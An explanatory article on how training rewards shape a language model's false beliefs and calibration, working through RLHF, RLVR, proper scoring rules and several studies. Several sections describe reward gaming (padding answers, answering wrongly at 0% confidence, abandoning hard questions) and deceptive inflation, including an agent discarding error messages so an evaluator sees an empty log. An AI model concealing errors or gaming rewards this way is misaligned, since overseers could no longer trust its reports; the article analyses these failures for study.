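# What supplies real-world consequences for a language model's false beliefs

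## How a false belief can cost a language model anything

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They often answer factual questions correctly, but they sometimes state falsehoods in the same even tone.

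A person who treats thin ice as thick falls in, but a language model faces no comparable consequence by default. When it treats something false as true, the error has consequences only if somebody has set up a training procedure that shifts the weights away from the wrong answer, or a task that fails because of it. These consequences imply nothing about whether the model minds being wrong.

### What each stage of training does with an error

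Developers build a language model in stages. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their developers publish the training process. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build the models, lists the stages as pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists them in the same order.

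In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate huge amounts of text. The model predicts the next token, and the algorithm compares that prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The standard penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for 1%.

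The training penalty therefore depends on how well a model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that gave "Sydney" a 1% probability at that point gets a large penalty, and a model that gave it a high probability gets a small one. Suppose nine pages in ten say Canberra and the rest say Sydney, in contexts that the model can't tell apart. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is then 90% Canberra and 10% Sydney, which matches how often people write each name and reflects the facts about Australia only as far as their writing does.

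Learning to imitate text can reward a model for tracking the truth, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy world where every subject has one correct attribute, and statements come in pairs that are either both correct or both filled in at random. A model predicts the second attribute better if it has already inferred whether the first was true, so an internal marker for truth lowers its prediction error. The toy world was designed to force this effect, so it doesn't show how far ordinary web text rewards tracking the truth. The same marker can also lead a model to continue with falsehoods, because the best prediction after a false statement is more of the same.

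Mid-training keeps the next-token prediction objective but uses more carefully chosen text. Supervised fine-tuning also keeps the objective. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, defines this stage as next-token prediction on prompts paired with responses. Training now penalizes the model for departing from the demonstrated response, even if that response is wrong.

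In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a whole response, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers sample several responses to each prompt, and human workers rank them by written norms, which typically include truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings and supplies the scores used to train the language model. A falsehood is penalized if the worker notices it, if it outweighs the response's merits, and if the reward model has learned the pattern. A worker who can't tell that a drug interaction is invented may well favor the response that includes it. Andrej Karpathy called RLHF more of a "vibe check" than a real goal, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*. Direct preference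 optimization, the method in Olmo 3's recipe, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it still relies on preferences to decide which response is better.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks whether the final answer matches a stored one or the program passes its unit tests. Raschka (2025) noted in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that RLVR was still used mostly for mathematics and code at the end of 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy calling RLVR "the de facto new major stage" of that year and saying that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining.

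A wrong answer under RLVR typically scores zero, and the update makes that attempt less likely relative to attempts that reached the right answer. This works only if scores differ between attempts, which is why the Olmo 3 team discarded prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so a false belief partway through isn't penalized if it doesn't affect the result. Raschka expects developers to score the explanations as well, but he also quotes the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which found that the benefit of step-by-step rewards didn't justify the extra computation. A hesitant wrong answer also gets the same zero as a confident one, which is why such scoring rewards guessing.

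A language model with tools can write a request, such as a search query or a few lines of Python, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is reading. Web search is an evidence tool, whose results may be false or irrelevant, while a code interpreter is a verification tool because it returns the determinate result of running the code. Results from either can immediately contradict a false belief. Raschka gives the example of a model looking up who won the 1998 football World Cup on a credible website instead of relying on memory. He thinks tool use largely explains the decline in hallucination, the confident assertion of plausible falsehoods, but he offers this as an impression rather than a measurement.

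When a language model acts in an environment, its output changes something, such as a code repository, a game or a simulated room. A model that acts in a loop like this is an agent. If an agent mistakes the only copy of a file for a spare and deletes it, its later steps fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues in which an agent moved through a virtual 3D space and received the names of unfamiliar objects as it looked at them ("This is a dax"). The experimenters then moved everything around and told the agent to pick up a dax. Its reward depended on whether it did, so a false belief about which object was the dax could directly reduce its reward.

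### Information and reward

Connecting a language model to an environment doesn't by itself give the model's false beliefs consequences for the model. SayCan, a robotics project that Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss, used a language model to split a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot succeeded or failed in the real world, but nobody trained the language model on the results.

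Feedback can reach a model as information or as reward. Information is text that the model reads during a task. Learning from it, which researchers call in-context learning, changes the current answer but not the weights, so the effect ends with the conversation. Reward changes the weights, which affects every later conversation.

In models that learn to search, training separates retrieved text from the text the model is meant to learn to write. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a model that looks things up while it reasons. The retrieved documents become part of the reasoning, but the training calculation skips them. *Search-R1* (2025) also masks retrieved text, and its two smaller models trained more stably and scored better with the mask than without it. Retrieving a page about Canberra therefore does not, in itself, add anything about Canberra to the weights.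 Training reinforces the habits of querying and reading that came before a rewarded answer.

### Where the belief is, and how to measure it

A modest sense of "belief" is enough here, in which a model believes whatever it treats as true. Researchers can measure this by the probability the model gives a claim, the confidence it states, or the answer it acts on. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. On one prominent view, a system has beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. A sceptic can accept all of these predictions and still deny that the system has beliefs.

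*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single degree of belief per case, inferred from some of a model's outputs, could predict the rest. The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case, each model gave three probability judgments and made thirteen decisions, some of them in the form of bets. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, one plain request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together. This supports measuring calibration by asking models for probabilities, though less so for weak models, whose willingness to act shifted with the wording even when the payoffs were identical.

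*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, relies instead on consistency, checking whether a model's beliefs hold up across several related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the weights or to one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model had just written. A belief in one conversation can thus differ from what the same weights produce in the next, and information changes that belief, whereas reward changes the weights.

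### Truthfulness and calibration on ten questions

Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's assertions are true, with an admission of ignorance counted as better than a false answer. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. A model can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other.

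Three models that each answer seven of ten questions correctly have the same accuracy, even if they state different levels of confidence. Model A might state 70% confidence every time, and Model B 95%. Model C might state 100% on five answers, all of them right, and 40% on the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A has one group and no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B has a gap of 0.95 − 0.70, so its ECE is 0.25. Model C has two groups, neither with a gap, so its ECE is also 0.

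For each answer, the Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It then averages these squares, and lower is better. For A that is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. For B it is (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10, or about 0.27, nearly all of it from three confident mistakes. For C it is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.12. Unlike ECE, the Brier score reflects the fact that a user can work out which answers to check from C's probabilities but not from A's.

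Neither ECE nor the Brier score measures truthfulness. A model that gets two of the ten questions right and states 20% confidence each time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, better than A's, although eight of its answers are false. If model C answers "I don't know" to the five questions it is unsure of, it avoids three false answers but gives up two right ones, so its accuracy falls from seven out of ten to five. Whether C has become more truthful depends on how much worse a false answer is than "I don't know", and someone has to decide that before training starts.

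### Five questions to ask of any feedback

What a source of feedback does to false beliefs depends on a handful of its properties.

1. Does it depend on truth? A unit test depends on what the code does. A ranking depends on what the person doing the ranking takes to be so.
2. Does it depend on stated confidence? If not, a mistake at 99% costs exactly as much as a mistake at 51%, and nothing pushes the two apart.
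3. How noisy is it? A forecaster who rightly gives rain a 70% chance still sees three dry days in ten, so a single outcome says little about the forecast.
4. How late does it come? An error message arrives within a second. The result of an election may arrive after the developer has replaced the model that predicted it.
5. Can a model satisfy it without being right?

A reward can depend on the truth without requiring a model to commit to an answer. *MaskSearch* (2025), a study of training models to search, gives an example. One of its rewards measured how many of the reference answer's tokens appeared in the response. The model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material, which raised the reward but lowered the quality. With a penalty for length, it listed candidate answers within the space allowed, so it could still include the right words without committing to them. A reward from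 another model that judged the answers did much better, by 34.71 and 19.48 on the study's measure, though some of that advantage may come from the resemblance between reward and test, since a model also did the final grading.

For the four sources of feedback that training and use supply, the answers look roughly like this at the outset.

| Source | Depends on truth? | Depends on stated confidence? | Noise | Delay | Can a model satisfy it without being right? |
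|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Yes, if the stored answer or test is sound | Not if it scores only right or wrong | Low | Seconds | Yes: lucky guesses, padding, weak tests |
| Tool feedback | Running code: yes, about what ran. Search: only if the page is true | No | Low for code, higher for search | Seconds | Yes: code can run and still solve the wrong problem |
| Environment or world | Yes, about the outcome | Only if the scoring asks for a probability | High for single events | Seconds to years | Yes: luck, or a flaw in the environment |
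| Human approval | Only as far as the person can tell | Through the impression it makes | High | Seconds to days | Yes: by pleasing or persuading |

### Sutton's objection and the reply to it

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he says a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He argues that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, so that experience can later check the guess against it. He thinks a language model's setup doesn't allow this check. "There's no goal" and "There's no ground truth", so there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, he says, the right thing is whatever earns the reward.

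Patel objected that a model predicting the next token is making a prediction, and is updated when the actual token is unexpected. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to that action. This repeats the Canberra point that pretraining does measure error, but against the text.

The stronger reply is that training no longer ends with pretraining. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a short essay published shortly before the interview, points out that models now also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which took up half of Grok 4's training computation. It argues that models get grounding from this "consequential feedback (rewards)". Patel made the same point in the interview, citing models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded the point for mathematics, where a model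 can have the goal of finding a proof, but not for the empirical world, whose consequences, he said, a learner has to find out by experience.

When a rule can check a model's answer in training, a wrong answer loses reward. For facts about the world, the checker usually compares the answer with a key that a person wrote, so the reward is only as accurate as that key. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such indirectness prevents a model's words from referring to the world. They observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it through what others have told them. They also argue that RLHF with a truthfulness norm gives a model the function of producing true statements. But their subject is what a model's words refer to, and they say outright that accuracy is irrelevant to this. A model can therefore refer to uranium without facing any consequence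 for a mistake about it.

Sutton also demanded that feedback come during normal operation, which reinforcement learning before release doesn't provide. He repeated this in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that people do a lot of post-training to make the model's knowledge correct and then freeze it. Javed, his former student and co-founder, named two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models of the coding tool Cursor, whose weights change in response to batches of data from many users. Without such an arrangement, a false answer to a user doesn't change the weights, and it can have a consequence in training only if the exchange ends up in the data for a later model.

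## Theory: which answer each reward makes best

We can work out much of what a reward does to false beliefs before training a model on it. For a question the model is unsure about, we list the responses it could give and calculate the average reward for each. When training goes well, it pushes the model toward the response with the highest average. Pretraining has no reward of this kind, so it needs a different argument. We cover it first because later rewards act on the false beliefs that pretraining leaves behind.

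### Why error-free text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider the best case for pretraining, in which the text contains no falsehoods and as many honest admissions of ignorance as one likes. They prove that a model can learn from such text and still state falsehoods. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

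The proof goes through an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are true. The other half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. With V for the number of valid responses, they show that

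error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the model and the training text in how much probability they put above the cutoff.

Sorting mistakes come in two kinds, and each implies mistakes in writing. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood more than 1/E of its output, while the same falsehood made up only 1/(2E) of the sorting test, which is where the factor of two comes from. If the model rejects a true statement, it has given that statement no more than the cutoff of 1/E. But a model with a small δ puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. The true statements below the cutoff can hold a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest must be on falsehoods.

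Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ weren't small, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would lower the training penalty, and once training has settled, no such easy improvement remains. Kalai and colleagues call this calibration, but it's much weaker than a match between stated confidence and accuracy, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has it.

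For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern lets a model infer a date it has never seen. For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, so a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% wrong. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is about the same as the share of facts that appear once.

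For country capitals, which every large collection of text repeats many times, the bound is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound fits book and article references less well, since models have often invented them even though texts tend to mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest a separate cause, a model that represents the material badly. Their clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which chose each word using only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has.

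Later training can still remove the errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ. Whether a model moves toward answering "I don't know" depends on what the next stage of training rewards.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model has an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model gets 0.30 on average for giving that answer, whatever confidence it states, and 0 for saying "I don't know".

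Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that admitting ignorance is never the best response to right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right. They mainly criticize benchmarks, because developers use the scores to decide which models and methods to keep. Only one of the ten influential evaluations they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. The argument also applies to RLVR when its reward is the same right-or-wrong grade.

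The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. An answer with chance p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average. That is more than the 0 for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With a penalty of L = 1, the answer with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40, so abstaining is better. Guessing would beat abstaining only if the penalty were below 3/7, or about 0.43. Replacing the penalty with a credit of L/(1 + L) for "I don't know" has the same effect.

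Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. If a correct answer earns one point, o4-mini scores higher when wrong answers lose nothing, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

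Someone still has to choose L, and no single value suits every question, because inventing the load limit of an elevator does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that an unsure model can guess if there is no penalty and abstain if there is one. They tried this on four frontier models, but concede that real users rarely state a threshold. An error penalty also does not depend on how confident the model says it is in its answer.

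### Paying for honest confidence

A model's stated confidence affects its reward only if the reward formula includes it. A proper scoring rule scores probabilities so that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score and log loss, which is used in pretraining, are both proper scoring rules.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a proper scoring rule with the ordinary reward for being right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has chance p of being right, the average works out to

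p² − (q − p)².

An answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.09 if the model states a confidence of 0.3. If the model states a confidence of 1, the expected reward falls to 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40, the same as for guessing under the one-point error penalty.

Both halves of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from the formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right, because p² grows with p. The second half depends on rewarding correctness as well as calibration. If only calibration were rewarded, a model could get a perfect score by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest 30% guess would lose 0.21 on average.

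With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, the worry comes true. The 0.3 answer, honestly labeled, earns

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

When the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, it earns more on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. This happens because log loss heavily penalizes right answers given with low confidence. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns 1 − 4.6 = −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

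Damani and colleagues give the exact condition. Write S(p, 1) for the penalty when the answer is right and S(p, 0) for the penalty when it is wrong, both at honest confidence p, and λ for the reward for correctness. A better answer always earns at least as much as a worse one if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough for every p. This is why Damani and colleagues require a bounded scoring rule.

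RLCR and the error penalty reward different behavior when a model is unsure. If the model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, the one-point penalty makes "I don't know" the better response. RLCR scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, worth 0 at best, so the model does better by guessing and stating 30% confidence. This does no harm to a reader who takes the stated confidence into account, and may help, but a reader who ignores it gets a false answer seven times in ten.

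### Rewards that leave nothing to gain from being wrong

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze rewards of this type in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The reward can be any pair of smooth functions, with f(c) for a right answer at stated confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They find that a model can't gain by being wrong on purpose or by misstating its confidence if and only if the pair meets three conditions.

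1. The slopes balance, so that f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c. This makes honest confidence a point where small changes don't pay.
2. That shared ratio is never positive. In plain terms, more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches 0, a right answer pays no less than a wrong one.

If the ratio is strictly negative everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimum. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has a ratio of 0, so it passes only in a weak sense, rewarding neither errors nor honesty. RLCR's ratio is −2, and it only just meets the third condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the third condition, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. A bounded penalty can therefore still be too large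 relative to the correctness reward.

The penalty for confident error doesn't strictly have to be bounded either, because the third condition restricts the reward only near zero confidence. Tan and colleagues build a reward with an unbounded penalty, using f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer loses about 3.6 points at 99% confidence and about 8.2 at 99.99%, but the model still gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

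They also connect these rewards to the exam penalties by treating one question as if it appeared in many quizzes at once, each with its own penalty and so its own threshold for answering. A stated confidence of 30% then means answering in every quiz with a threshold below 30% and skipping the others. Adding up the quiz scores, with any nonnegative weights, gives a reward that meets all three conditions. RLCR corresponds to giving lenient quizzes more weight than strict ones, while equal weights give the reward with unlimited penalties for confident error.

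The table shows what the 0.3 answer scores under each reward. Saying "I don't know" (with a stated confidence of 0 where the reward requires one) scores 0 under all of them.

| Reward | Average when the model states 30% | Average when it states 100% | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | Guess, at any confidence |
| Error penalty of 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
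| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | −0.40 | Guess, stating 30% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | −1.10 | Give up, stating 0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.31 | No lower limit | Give up, stating 0% |
| Equal weight on all quizzes | 0.05 | No lower limit | Guess, stating 30% |

A developer could easily miss this kind of gaming. Under log loss, giving up improves a model's reward only on questions where its chances of being right are poor. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy could rise during training while the model abandons the hard questions.

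### Two aims that share an optimum and still conflict

By the RLCR theorem, the RLCR reward is highest when a model gives its best answer and states its confidence honestly. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for both at once still makes the two goals conflict, and they prove a version of this claim.

The proof concerns a model's possible attempts at a single question. It assumes that the model is overconfident on average and that it is more confident in its right attempts than in its wrong ones. A training step that improves accuracy moves probability toward right attempts, which raises average confidence, although correcting overconfidence requires lowering it. A step that lowers average confidence moves probability away from confident attempts, which are right more often, so accuracy falls. Formally, the two gradients (the directions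 in which the weights should move to serve each aim) have a negative inner product.

The proof is limited because it holds accuracy fixed while adjusting confidence, whereas training changes both. Suppose 40% of attempts are right, with confidence of 0.9 on right attempts and 0.8 on wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 too high. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from wrong attempts to right ones, average confidence rises to 0.85 but accuracy rises to 0.50, so the excess shrinks to 0.35 and calibration improves. In general, moving probability from wrong attempts to right ones raises average confidence by at most as much as it raises accuracy. The conflict that Ma and colleagues prove is therefore between training for accuracy and a step that lowers confidence toward a fixed accuracy figure, which is narrower than the "fundamental gradient conflict" described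 in their abstract.

The two aims can also interfere under RLCR in a simpler way. At stated confidence q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 0.6 at 30%, and 0.1 at 5%, compared with 1.0 under right-or-wrong scoring. The optimum is unchanged, and a right answer always gets more reward. But a model that has learned to state low confidence on hard questions has little to gain by solving them, so if it learns this before it learns the mathematics, it may learn the mathematics slowly. Many training algorithms, including the one Ma and colleagues use, rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, which would offset part of this.

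Their experiments with Qwen3-8B, an open model, loosely fit that account. RLCR scored lower than ordinary RLVR with the same kind of prompt on two years of the AIME, a hard mathematics competition (32.8% against 40.0%, and 24.1% against 28.3%). It scored slightly higher on the three easier sets. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the larger drop amounts to about two problems.

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DCPO, which rewards two parts of the text separately. The reasoning and answer get the right-or-wrong reward, and the stated confidence gets a reward for coming close to a target. Neither reward affects the other part, so a correct answer earns a full point at any stated confidence. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO achieved 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

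As Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the success rate of a group of attempts and the outcome of the attempt in question (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For the 0.3 answer, the target is about 0.65 if the attempt is right and 0.15 if it is wrong. A model that can't tell whether its attempt is right does best by stating 15%, since 70% of its attempts are wrong. The reward therefore favors such a model understating its 30% chance of being right, even though DCPO had the best average calibration in these experiments.

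### When the reward is approval

In RLHF, no stored answer decides the reward. A toy model, made up for illustration and not taken from the research literature, makes the difference visible. Suppose a judge approves every right answer and catches a wrong one with probability d. Approval is worth 1 and rejection 0. The expected reward is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − p).

If a judge catches every error, d = 1 and the expected reward is p, the same as from a perfect answer checker. If a judge catches 40% of errors, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.72. "I don't know" would need a reward above 0.72 to be the better choice, and few people would value it that highly.

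The model has two ways to increase its reward. If it raises its chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.4, it gains 0.04. If it makes its errors harder to notice, so that the judge catches 30% instead of 40%, it gains 0.07. Concealing errors adds more reward than an equal improvement in accuracy whenever the model's error rate is higher than the share of errors the judge catches. The incentive to conceal is therefore strongest, relative to accuracy, when the model is often wrong and the judge catches few errors. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with the same judge, a 10-point improvement in accuracy adds 0.04, while a 10-point drop in the share of errors caught adds only 0.01.

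The calculation leaves out how hard each change is. Ten points of accuracy in organic chemistry may take a great deal of training and a smoother explanation very little, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The calculation also assumes that the judge never rejects a right answer. If the judge does so with probability e, being right is worth d − e more than being wrong, so a right answer earns no more than a wrong one when e equals d.

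Stated confidence can have the opposite effect here from its effect under RLCR. If an assured tone makes the judge less likely to check, so that d falls from 0.4 to 0.3, claiming 95% confidence in the 0.3 answer earns an extra 0.07. Whether people respond to tone this way is a question for experiments.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a more general result about judges with limited information. The evaluator is ideal in most respects. They know what a good outcome is and that they see only part of what the system did. From what they see, they infer what might have happened, and they score the system by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Standard RLHF then trains the system to maximize this score instead of the true one.

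The evaluator overestimates some courses of action and underestimates others. On average,

observed score − true score = overestimation − underestimation.

Switching from the behavior that is truly best to the one with the best observed score can't raise the true score, which was already at its maximum. The observed score rises unless the two behaviors' observed scores were already equal. The observed score therefore increases relative to the true score, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The paper calls it deceptive inflation when overestimation rises and improves the observed score. Less underestimation is harmless in itself, but a system can give up real value to get it, for example by spending effort on displaying its good work. The paper calls this overjustification. Neither failure requires an intention to deceive.

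In the toy model, the observed score is 0.72 and the true score is 0.30, an overestimate of 0.42. Better accuracy and better concealment both raise the reward, but accuracy reduces the overestimate to 0.36, while concealment increases it to 0.49. A follow-up on agents, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), defines evaluation error as this same difference between observed and true return.

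*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives an example in which an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, which leaves the log empty. The paper models the evaluator's suspicion as an adjustable probability that an empty log hides an error. The lower that probability, the more the agent gains by hiding its errors.

Developers who knew exactly what evaluators see and what they infer from it could correct for some of this. The paper gives cases in which a training method that models the evaluators' beliefs can recover the true reward from their choices. Usually some ambiguity remains, and nobody has a complete model of a real evaluator's beliefs.

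### From the best answer to the trained model

These results identify the best response under each reward, but they don't show that training will find it. Tan and colleagues compared several of these rewards on Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model. Accuracy on the hard questions in three of their datasets was as follows.

| Reward | BigMath (mathematics) | DeepMath-103K (mathematics) | HotpotQA-Modified (reading, with passages missing) |
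|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Equal weight on all quizzes | 31.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The theory mostly distinguishes the rewards correctly. Accuracy collapsed only under the two that reward deliberate errors, and the models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the calculations show is the best answer.

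It does less well at predicting when this happens. With the doubled Brier penalty, a model should give up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. On BigMath, the model kept trying the hard questions, though it got under a third of them right. On DeepMath-103K, it gave up on almost every question, including the easy ones, 53% of which a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered correctly. Damani and colleagues got similarly mixed results with log loss, which led to total collapse in a toy guessing game but none on HotpotQA. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already tries, so a model that never happens to give up and state 0% can't learn that doing so earns more reward. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when models give up to future work.

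The results for the equal-weights reward depart from the theory in the other direction. This reward satisfies every condition, so the model gains nothing by being wrong, yet accuracy on the hard DeepMath-103K questions still fell by almost 13 points. At the low confidence levels that suit hard questions, being right adds less reward than it does under RLCR (0.36 compared with 0.6 at a stated confidence of 30%). That may have slowed learning, but results from one small model aren't enough to tell.

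The proofs also take p as given, but a real model has to estimate it. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, and the probability describes what a predictor with limited information can tell. A proper scoring rule rewards the best estimate the model can form on its training questions. No theorem guarantees that the model's way of estimating will work on kinds of questions that weren't in training.

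## Controlled training runs scored by an answer checker

A good way to find out how a reward affects false beliefs is to train two copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, recommends this design, with all runs starting from the same saved copy of a model, rewards assigned at random, the data and computing budget fixed, and each run repeated with several random seeds. Most published comparisons don't meet all these conditions, but a few come close enough to test the calculations about rewards.

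### Rewarding answers alone, or answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues ran such a comparison for RLCR, the reward that subtracts a Brier penalty from the point for a right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. A HotpotQA question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two that are needed to answer it and eight that are irrelevant. A third of the adapted questions included both needed paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model could only guess at many answers or rely on memory. The checker accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the stored one.

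One copy of the model was trained with ordinary RLVR and another with RLCR. Both were tested on HotpotQA and six other datasets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (facts), MATH500 and GSM8K (mathematics), CommonsenseQA, and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other six | ECE, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
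| RLVR plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

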